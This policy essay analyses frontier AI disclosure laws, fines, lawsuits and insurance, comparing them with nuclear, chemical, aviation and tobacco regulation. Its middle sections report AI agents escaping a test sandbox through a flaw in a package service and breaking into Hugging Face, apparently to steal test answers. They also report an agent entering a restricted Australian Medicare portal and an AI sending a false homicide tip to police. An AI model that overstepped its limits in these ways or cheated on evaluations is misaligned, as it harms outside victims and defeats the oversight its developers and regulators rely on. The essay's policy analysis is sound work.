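The main American disclosure law is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires the most of frontier developers with more than $500m in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a report on the model's abilities, its intended uses and the company's assessment of catastrophic risks, as the think tank Brookings explains. The large developers must also send the state a summary,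 normally every three months, of the risks from using their own models internally.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the three laws in effect create a national standard, because developers will operate in those states as well as everywhere else.

The European Union's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most capable ones must also test them, reduce the risks they pose to society, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

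California gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours. The European code allows two to 15 days depending on the harm, with five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

| Law | When it applies | Largest fine | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | $1m per violation | None required |
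| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | $1m, then $3m for later violations | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 | $1m, then $3m for later violations | Annual audit |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher | Outside evaluators under the voluntary code, with exceptions |

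Anthropic took in $1m every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the American fines are trivial for it. The European fine, at 3% of revenue, is much larger. Based on 2025 revenue, it would be $390m for OpenAI and about $12bn for Alphabet, which took in more than $400bn that year. In the earlier example, with a $100bn prize and a 50% chance of detection, the penalty had to be about $8bn to make companies run the tests. Europe could therefore deter Alphabet but not OpenAI, even though OpenAI is under more financial pressure to hurry. The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing, which is close to a strong measure.

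A small fine might still matter if it comes with a scandal. Suppose that reporting an accident costs a company $17m in lost sales, and that an accident it hides has a 50% chance of coming out anyway. With no fine, the company saves money on average by hiding the accident unless exposure would cost it more than $34m in sales. A $1m fine for hiding it lowers that threshold to $33m, so nearly all the pressure to report in this example comes from how customers would react to a cover-up. The numbers are invented, though $17m is a thousandth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

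### Eleven months of SB 53

The public can't find out how many incidents companies have reported to California. The legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law, and the first annual summary isn't due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

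The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this problem. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The attorney general has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion.

In February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project made one of the early accusations under SB 53, based on OpenAI's own documents. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI disputes this and says the framework's language was ambiguous, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. If ambiguity is a good defense, SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep phrases such as "may consider" in their frameworks.

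Companies can also change their promises, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February, the law's second month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Zhu compared framework revisions and found no sign that companies became more open about such changes after the law took effect.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, Scott Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, and the government checks their claims. Singer and colleagues concede that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.) This is a reasonable defense of a first law, but it depends on the evidence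 reaching the government. OpenAI's accidents in 2026 tested whether it would.

### The incidents that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks and put the models in a sealed environment. The only way out was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in it, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days.

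Hugging Face detected the break-in, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. But Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. The laws in California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, which can mean an injury or, at the top end, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1bn in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if all of these conditions hold:

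- The model used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to provoke that behavior.
- The incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's agents may have met the first condition, though perhaps they were just using every available means to finish a task. They probably met the second, because the test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The third is the hardest to establish, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. A company therefore has to report an incident only if it already knows how dangerous the incident was, even though the report is meant to help the government find that out.

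The breach of an Australian government website was harder for outsiders to discover. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed public and non-public files. According to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026), OpenAI did not tell the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, and said it had found no evidence that the model reached any individual's records.

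That was 84 days after the breach. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said it took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The agents may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The Australian government may have caused some of the delay in informing the public. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays inside the government.

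The main difference between the two cases seems to be whether the victim noticed. Hugging Face caught the intruders and published first, so OpenAI had little choice but to explain itself. In the Australian case, the company knew what had happened, but the government didn't find out for months. SB 53 would not have helped much even with a broader definition of an incident. Its reporting period starts only when the company discovers the problem, and the report goes to an emergency office in California, which would do little to help the operators of a statistics portal in Canberra.

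California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents in tests more than 80 times but had told the public about only 27 of these cases. It is hard to say whether that is scandalous without knowing what the other cases were. Some may have been trivial, but under present laws OpenAI decides for itself which ones were.

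Other companies' records are even harder to judge. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that by late July only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed models escaping their controls. Meta later disclosed incidents too. A company with no published escapes may have excellent security, poor monitoring, or a reluctance to disclose. Bonta sued the company that had published the most, which gives companies an incentive to publish less.

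After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and interacted improperly with government websites, the White House told companies that reporting security incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional", according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*. This was a big change of tone from the voluntary Accord only weeks earlier. But a White House warning is weaker than a statute because it doesn't define an incident or set a deadline or a fine.

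### A better reporting rule

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or expose a security failure, even if nobody is hurt. The requirement would also cover unreleased models, which are often a company's most capable and may run with fewer safeguards. Arnold and Llerena would also give state agencies powers to investigate, because the existing laws require companies to report little more than a date and a short description.

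One objection is that the state would receive more reports than it could handle. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. Arnold and Llerena respond that most reports could take little work, since companies could send a brief notice first and details later, or combine minor incidents into a periodic report.

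They also warn that if a company must report what its risk assessments find, but no law sets how thorough the assessments must be, it can avoid reporting by not looking very hard. The complaint against OpenAI illustrates the problem. According to the complaint, the company claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Reporting rules therefore need minimum standards for monitoring, or they will reward companies for not finding problems.

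Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) reached a similar view three years earlier. It raised doubts about general disclosure rules, registration and licensing, but favored reports of adverse events and audits with government oversight. These would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without building an enormous new agency.

### What lawsuits have achieved

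Liability has an advantage over disclosure rules, because a victim with a good case can sue even if no regulator takes an interest. Under both negligence and strict liability, though, the victim has to prove that the company caused the harm. Some harms from AI are easy to trace to a company. When a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, the family may have the whole conversation. But somebody who loses money to an AI-written scam probably won't know which model wrote it.

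Lawsuits over harm to children have already changed products. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had met OpenAI's Sam Altman about the case, thought the company was working quickly on changes. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November after several families sued it. Both changes came before any verdict, so bad publicity and pressure from officials may have mattered as much as the threat of damages.

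The largest payment so far was in a copyright case. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5bn for downloading pirated books, or around $3,000 for each of about half a million books. The total was more than the company's revenue that quarter.

Copyright law can produce unusually large payments because the victims are easy to identify and can sue as a group. American law also sets damages of up to $150,000 for each work deliberately copied, without any proof of financial loss. At that maximum, half a million books could have cost Anthropic $75bn. No law sets comparable damages for letting an AI agent escape, so a frontier developer has paid far more for how it acquired some books than any current safety law could make it pay for endangering the public. A legislature that wanted liability to improve safety could set fixed damages for specific failures, such as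 a break-in by a company's AI agents.

States can also sue when individual victims can't or won't. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026. The state's Attorney General alleges that they put speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety and ignored repeated warnings. The suit makes ten claims, including negligence and strict liability, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

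California's case matters more here because it concerns harm to outsiders. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments, which is close to an economist's definition of an externality. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general relies mainly on California's much older and more general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, rather than on SB 53, and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment.

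The penalty under the unfair competition law is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the state has sued both OpenAI's foundation and its company. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total across the two defendants would be $400,000, or about 16 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. But the number of violations could be very large if California can show that OpenAI misled users about safety. In 2022, a California appeals court approved penalties of about $302m against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

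The court orders that Bonta wants could matter more than the money, because a judge could tell OpenAI how to run its tests. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its testing before release. The timing suggests the lawsuit may have played a part, but it can't be the only reason, because Altman had already promised in September to bring in outside evaluators.

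### Near misses and insurance

Even a perfect court would have charged OpenAI very little for the Hugging Face attack. The intruders accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or data. Damages normally depend on the harm done, but this incident was frightening because of what a more capable group of agents might have done. Liability also falls short in the worst cases, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

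Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed getting around both problems by adding punitive damages to small cases, to reflect the catastrophe that the same conduct risked. Suppose an escape does $1m of damage, and one escape in 10,000 would lead to a $10tn disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $1bn per escape, so the company would pay about $1bn each time. It could afford this, and it would pay before a disaster made the money impossible to collect. The weakness is that a court would have to estimate the probability, which I invented for this example, and two honest experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of a hundred.

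Insurers could do some of this estimating, because they lose money if they get it wrong. But they can reward a company for being careful only up to the amount they cover. In the earlier example, extra tests cost $4bn and cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. That would lower the fair premium on a $1bn policy by about $10m. The saving would pay for the tests only if the policy covered $400bn, about three times what the world's insurers pay out for natural disasters in a typical recent year.

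Insurance looks more useful for moderate harms, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files, but some insurers are retreating from covering even these. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Insurers set prices using records of past losses, and few such records exist for AI. Publishing anonymous incident data would help them set prices, so a better disclosure law might also make liability work better.

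### Do companies let such rules pass?

These laws are weak partly because legislators removed the stronger provisions. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits, a way to shut models down and incident reports within 72 hours. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did eight of California's members of Congress, who called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

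Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He may be right, but SB 1047 also required reports only for incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument as under SB 53. The bill's audits are a better reason to regret the veto, because they would have begun in January 2026, months before the agents escaped. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they don't regret opposing the bill. Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate AI instead.

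The next bills were cut back before they became law. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the cuts to SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the changes in New York.

| | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| California, from SB 1047 to SB 53 | Outside audits, a shutdown mechanism, reports within 72 hours | No audits or shutdown mechanism, reports within 15 days |
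| California, drafts of SB 53 | Fines of up to $10m, and a wider range of reportable incidents | Fines of up to $1m, with several categories limited to actual harm |
| New York, RAISE Act | Fines of $10m, then $30m for later violations | Fines of $1m, then $3m |

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. Governor Kathy Hochul justified the changes to New York's bill by saying that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That explains why she wanted clearer definitions, but not why the fine, which was already specific, fell from $10m to $1m.

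Illinois is the main evidence that disclosure laws don't simply get weaker over time. It took California's weakened law as a model and added audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. The developer still hires the auditor, which was the central fault in Gujarat. But a reformer can fairly say that California's weak law made the stronger Illinois law possible.

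Federal politicians have tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which OpenAI supported, according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal bill on mandatory reviews stalled on 29 September 2026, the day the companies signed the voluntary Accord. Democrats won both houses of Congress that November, which may improve such a bill's chances, although Trump could still veto it.

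The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favors light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100m in commitments. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act. Meta set up political groups of its own. Anthropic gave $20m in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI rules. These sums are much larger than a $1m fine, so the donors were presumably thinking about future laws.

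| Company | Support for binding rules | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 and funded Public First Action | Asked for changes that softened SB 1047, then gave it only lukewarm support |
| OpenAI | Asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53 | Opposed SB 1047 and supported the moratorium on state rules |
| Google | Signed the EU code | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Meta | Called SB 53 a positive step once it had passed | Opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU code |
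| SpaceX, including xAI | Musk supported SB 1047, and xAI signed the EU code's safety chapter | xAI sued California over a separate law on disclosing training data |

The industry isn't united, and neither are the people inside each company. Wiener, who ran for Congress in 2026, received hundreds of thousands of dollars from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, although OpenAI's leaders had fought his first bill.

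In August, as the table shows, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suspected that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Safety and self-interest are both plausible motives, and a rule that suits OpenAI could still make the public safer. But the law's largest fine is $1m, so supporting it costs the company almost nothing. We would learn much more from its response to an American bill with Europe's penalty of 3% of revenue.

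## How did modest reform work in other industries?

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to judge it. The nuclear power, chemical, aircraft and tobacco industries have decades of experience with similar reforms, including peer inspection, voluntary codes, self-certification, taxes and lawsuits. The results range from impressive to disastrous, and a theory from 1992 explains much of the difference.

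### Persuasion with a penalty in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite picture a regulator's powers as a pyramid. Most of the work happens at the base, where inspectors try to persuade companies to fix problems. If a company won't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warning letters, then fines, then prosecution, and finally suspending or cancelling the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to persuasion.

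A regulator can handle both cooperative and uncooperative companies by starting with persuasion and escalating to punishment when persuasion fails. Always punishing wastes effort on companies that would have complied anyway and teaches them to hide problems from inspectors, while companies that don't care will exploit a regulator that only persuades. But starting with persuasion works only if companies believe that the regulator could and would escalate.

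The moderate penalties in the middle of the pyramid matter as much as the severe ones at the top. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator can only close a company, and that closing it would cost the company's customers $5bn a month. No regulator would do that over a late incident report, and the company knows it. If the regulator could also impose a $100m fine or suspend one product for two weeks, its threats would be more credible.

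Penalties also affect companies that never receive one. *Motivating Management* (2005) describes a survey in which most firms said that hearing about legal penalties against others had prompted them to review their own environmental programs. The news reminded them to check whether they were complying, and reassured them that competitors who cheated probably wouldn't get away with it. An AI company that fears falling behind competitors would value the same reassurance.

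Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, the regulator approves or rejects them, and breaking the approved rules is an offence. SB 53 doesn't give California the power to reject a company's framework, even one that is too vague to violate.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They had a selfish reason to do it, because another accident at any plant might have closed all of them.

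In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for oil companies and described how its inspections worked. About 20 people visited each site every two years. A third of them worked permanently for INPO, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and three or four more on preparation and review.

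INPO then graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A plant with a 5 had to shut down, but INPO hadn't given one since the late 1980s. At a dinner for everyone at the conference, INPO announced only the plants with a 1. A former executive compared getting a 1 to winning an Academy Award.

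The industry's mutual insurer saw the grades, though the public did not, and it charged lower premiums for plants with better grades. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. INPO also told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, when it found serious problems at a plant.

These pressures combined at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems at the plant, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's responses didn't satisfy INPO, and in March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, although the plant kept running during more than two years of persuasion, which is a long time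 given how serious the problems were.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) judged self-regulation in the nuclear industry a surprising success. Later figures support this view. The oil spill commission reported that by 2011 plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and the rate of radiation accidents had fallen by a factor of six. In its 2026 assessments, the NRC placed no American reactor in the worst three of its five performance categories.

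Researchers can't easily tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every nuclear utility joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules at the same time. INPO also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, after years of inspections by both INPO and the NRC, workers there discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether inspectors can be impartial when the industry pays them.

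The comparison with AI is limited mainly because most utilities in 1979 were local monopolies. A utility in Ohio lost nothing by showing an engineer from Georgia how its control room worked, whereas OpenAI would gain a great deal from two weeks inside Anthropic. But INPO says in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that plant operators kept sharing safety information even after some of them had to compete for customers. INPO also gives its annual budget as about $110m, which is eleven times that of the American government's center for testing AI models.

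Utilities need a licence from the NRC to run a reactor, and the NRC can revoke it. That is a strong measure, so INPO's record is better evidence for modest reform combined with a strong measure than for modest reform alone.

### Chemicals

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. By 1990, only 14% of Americans had a favorable opinion of chemical companies, down from 30% a decade earlier. In 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted a safety and environmental program called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

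The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies chose their own targets for results. Using less office paper could have met the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but it never did so for breaking the codes in the program's first decade.

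King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used federal emissions reports from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. For each plant, they added up the releases of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones. They then estimated what a typical plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry would have released that year. The measure of performance was

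relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

and a firm improved if this number, averaged over its plants, fell from one year to the next.

Members polluted more than comparable non-members to begin with, and they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox instead looked at firms that had joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left. Neither method showed any benefit from membership. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at the members' progress might have thought the program was working.

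King and Lenox suggest that a code without sanctions can work as a "smoke screen". A polluter that joins looks much like a careful member, and if something goes wrong, the polluter can say it followed accepted practice.

The economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger have since questioned the earlier method in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, because companies that choose to join may differ from the others in ways the data don't show. Some of the production figures were also unreliable, since a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. But when they used a method designed to deal with the first problem, they also found no reduction in pollution from membership, and in several versions of the analysis they found an increase.

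The same economists got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Another method gave a much smaller effect of 0.66 accidents, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting point. Even the smaller effect was worth $180m a year in avoided losses.

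One plausible explanation for the difference is that an explosion makes the news, wrecks the company's own plant and embarrasses its competitors, while a slow release of solvent does none of these things. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after Bhopal, and that this harm shrank after the industry set up its program. So companies had good reasons of their own to help each other prevent accidents, but much less reason to clean up slow releases that nobody noticed.

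From 2005, Responsible Care required members to get certificates from outside auditors, but this doesn't seem to have worked. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. The auditors mostly certified management systems, and a company can have well-documented systems and still have leaks. The program, like the White House Accord, also introduced auditors but no penalty.

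Voluntary programs with audits sometimes work. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that those that joined ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, complied better with government regulations. But the government had already written those regulations and could punish violators, so the standard only had to help companies comply.

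Researchers could test Responsible Care only because federal law made every sizable plant report its emissions. Nobody has a comparable record of what AI developers do inside their companies, so it would be much harder to tell whether self-regulation in AI was just for show. The comparison is also imperfect because chemical plants pollute every day, while the worst fears about AI are about rare events, which are more like explosions. Self-regulation might work better against explosions because they also damage the company's own plant, but an AI agent can do most of its damage to outsiders and leave its developer's business running.

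### Aircraft

A new type of airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The FAA can refuse, but it doesn't do all the checking itself. Congress has told it to delegate some of the work to manufacturers, and Boeing paid the people who did this work for the FAA at Boeing.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

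The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its investigation as *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report blames Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, but also "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it attributes to regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had grown too close to the company. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but its most damaging point doesn't depend on politics. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the plane had complied with the rules. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters that it was "compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America (2020).

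Business Jet Traveler (2020) reports that the committee also found "inherent conflicts of interest" in the delegation. In 2016, a Boeing employee with delegated authority raised concerns inside the company but didn't pass them to the FAA, and the design didn't change enough. The employee had the necessary knowledge in time, but independence mattered more than qualifications, as it did in the Gujarat audits.

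The FAA had serious powers in reserve. It grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, though only after the second crash and after most other countries had already done so. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, it capped production at 38 planes a month. But in routine oversight, Boeing's own employees decided what the FAA was told.

Delegation does not always fail. American regulators had used forms of it for decades while flying became extraordinarily safe, and no government could hire enough engineers to check every part itself. But the Boeing case is more worrying for AI than it first appears. Boeing's product kills customers when it fails, so the company had a stronger commercial reason to be careful than an AI developer has when the victims are strangers. Even so, a delay to fix the design would have cost Boeing sales to Airbus.

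The comparison is limited mainly because aviation has detailed standards based on decades of crash investigations. Investigators recovered the flight recorders and understood the basic problem within months. A body that certified AI models would start with weaker tests and probably have to rely even more on the developer's staff.

### Tobacco

Unlike chemical plants and airliners, which do harm when something goes wrong, cigarettes do harm when customers use them as the maker intends, so better safety procedures could never have solved the problem.

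Tobacco companies tried promises first. In 1954 they published a statement in hundreds of American newspapers, accepting people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business." In 1964 they adopted a code against advertising to young people. By 1991, a cartoon camel that advertised cigarettes was about as familiar to American six-year-olds as Mickey Mouse. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the effects of smoking.

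Compulsory measures had effects that researchers could count.

| Measure | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Partial bans on advertising | Little or no fall in smoking |
| Comprehensive bans on advertising | Roughly 6% less smoking |
| Tax that raises prices by 10% | About 4% fewer cigarettes sold in rich countries |
| Smoke-free workplaces | 3.8 percentage points fewer smokers, and about three fewer cigarettes a day for those who continue |

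The advertising estimates come from a comparison of 22 rich countries by the economists Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka. These estimates fit the failure of the voluntary codes, because a company that can't advertise in one place will spend the money in another. The workplace figures come from a 2002 review of 26 studies by Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz, who also found that letting people smoke in some areas roughly halved the effect.

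Smoking bans also protect people who don't smoke, which makes them the closest parallel to regulating AI's externalities. After Scotland banned smoking in enclosed public places in 2006, admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies at nine hospitals fell by 17% in a year, compared with 4% in England, which had no ban yet. The Scottish figure probably overstates the effect of a ban. When England introduced its own in 2007, a study of the whole country found that heart attack admissions fell by 2.4%.

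Lawsuits against tobacco companies worked partly as a tax on cigarettes. In 1998, the largest companies agreed to pay 46 American states $206bn over 25 years, and immediately raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. That was around a fifth of the price of a pack, and a rise of that size would usually cut sales by about 8%. The settlement also restricted advertising and made the companies publish millions of internal documents.

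Taxes, smoking bans and damages were modest reforms because they left the tobacco companies in private hands and free to sell cigarettes. They worked even though the industry's profits depended on the harm. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with about 12% in 2022. This is the best evidence in this section that modest reform can work despite bad incentives. But researchers had tied smoking to lung cancer by 1950, and the big settlement came 48 years later. The industry spent much of that time arguing that the science was unsettled.

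AI differs from tobacco in two ways that matter for policy. First, almost any fall in smoking improves health, so a government can tax every packet of cigarettes. A tax on every use of AI would discourage useful and dangerous work alike, without giving developers any extra reason to test their models. Second, governments could adjust their tobacco policies over many years as hospitals counted the victims, but if the harm from AI is a single catastrophe, there will be no chance to adjust the policy afterwards.

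### What made the difference?

Nuclear power fits the theory of responsive regulation best. Responsible Care used persuasion without escalation. The aviation regulator could escalate, but it relied on the company to tell it when to do so. Tobacco fits least well, because persuading the companies can't make cigarettes safe.

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Aircraft | Tobacco | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
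|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one company's failure hurt the others? | Yes | Yes | A little | Yes | In part |
| Can outsiders see failures? | Inspectors can | Accidents, and emissions through federal reports | Mostly after a crash | In health statistics, after decades | Often only if the victim notices |
| Are there few companies? | 26 utilities | About 160 members among 1,500 firms | One American maker of large airliners | A handful | Five main American developers |
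| Is there a penalty in reserve? | Closure and dearer insurance | Expulsion, but the association never used it | Grounding | Taxes and damages, after decades | Large in Europe, small or erratic in the United States |

Having few companies helps because each one bears a larger share of any damage to the industry's reputation. Suppose, for illustration, that an accident costs an industry $26bn in lost trust, spread evenly. In an industry of 26 companies, each loses $1bn and has good reason to worry about how the worst of the others behaves. Among 1,500 companies, each loses about $17m and will probably leave the problem to others. Five AI developers would lose $5.2bn each. The United States clearly has few AI developers, though those in other countries would be outside any American industry group.

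But having only a few companies in an industry is not enough to make reform work, as tobacco and aviation show. A small group of companies can also cooperate to mislead the public, as tobacco companies did, and a government may hesitate to punish the country's only maker of large airliners. The same hesitation could protect an AI company that the government considers essential to staying ahead of China.

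AI companies only partly share a reputation. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face alarmed people about AI in general, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited it when he called for the whole industry to slow down, as you would expect if one company's accident hurts the others. However, a business that stops trusting OpenAI can move to Anthropic the same day, whereas nobody could switch to a different reactor after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. An accident at one AI company may therefore increase its rivals' sales, unless it is so bad that governments restrict the whole industry.

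Outsiders can't easily see failures in frontier AI. The Australian government, for example, learned of the Medicare breach only when OpenAI reported it. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could eventually do what INPO's inspectors do, but they would need the same access at every developer and would have to report to someone with the power to act on their findings.

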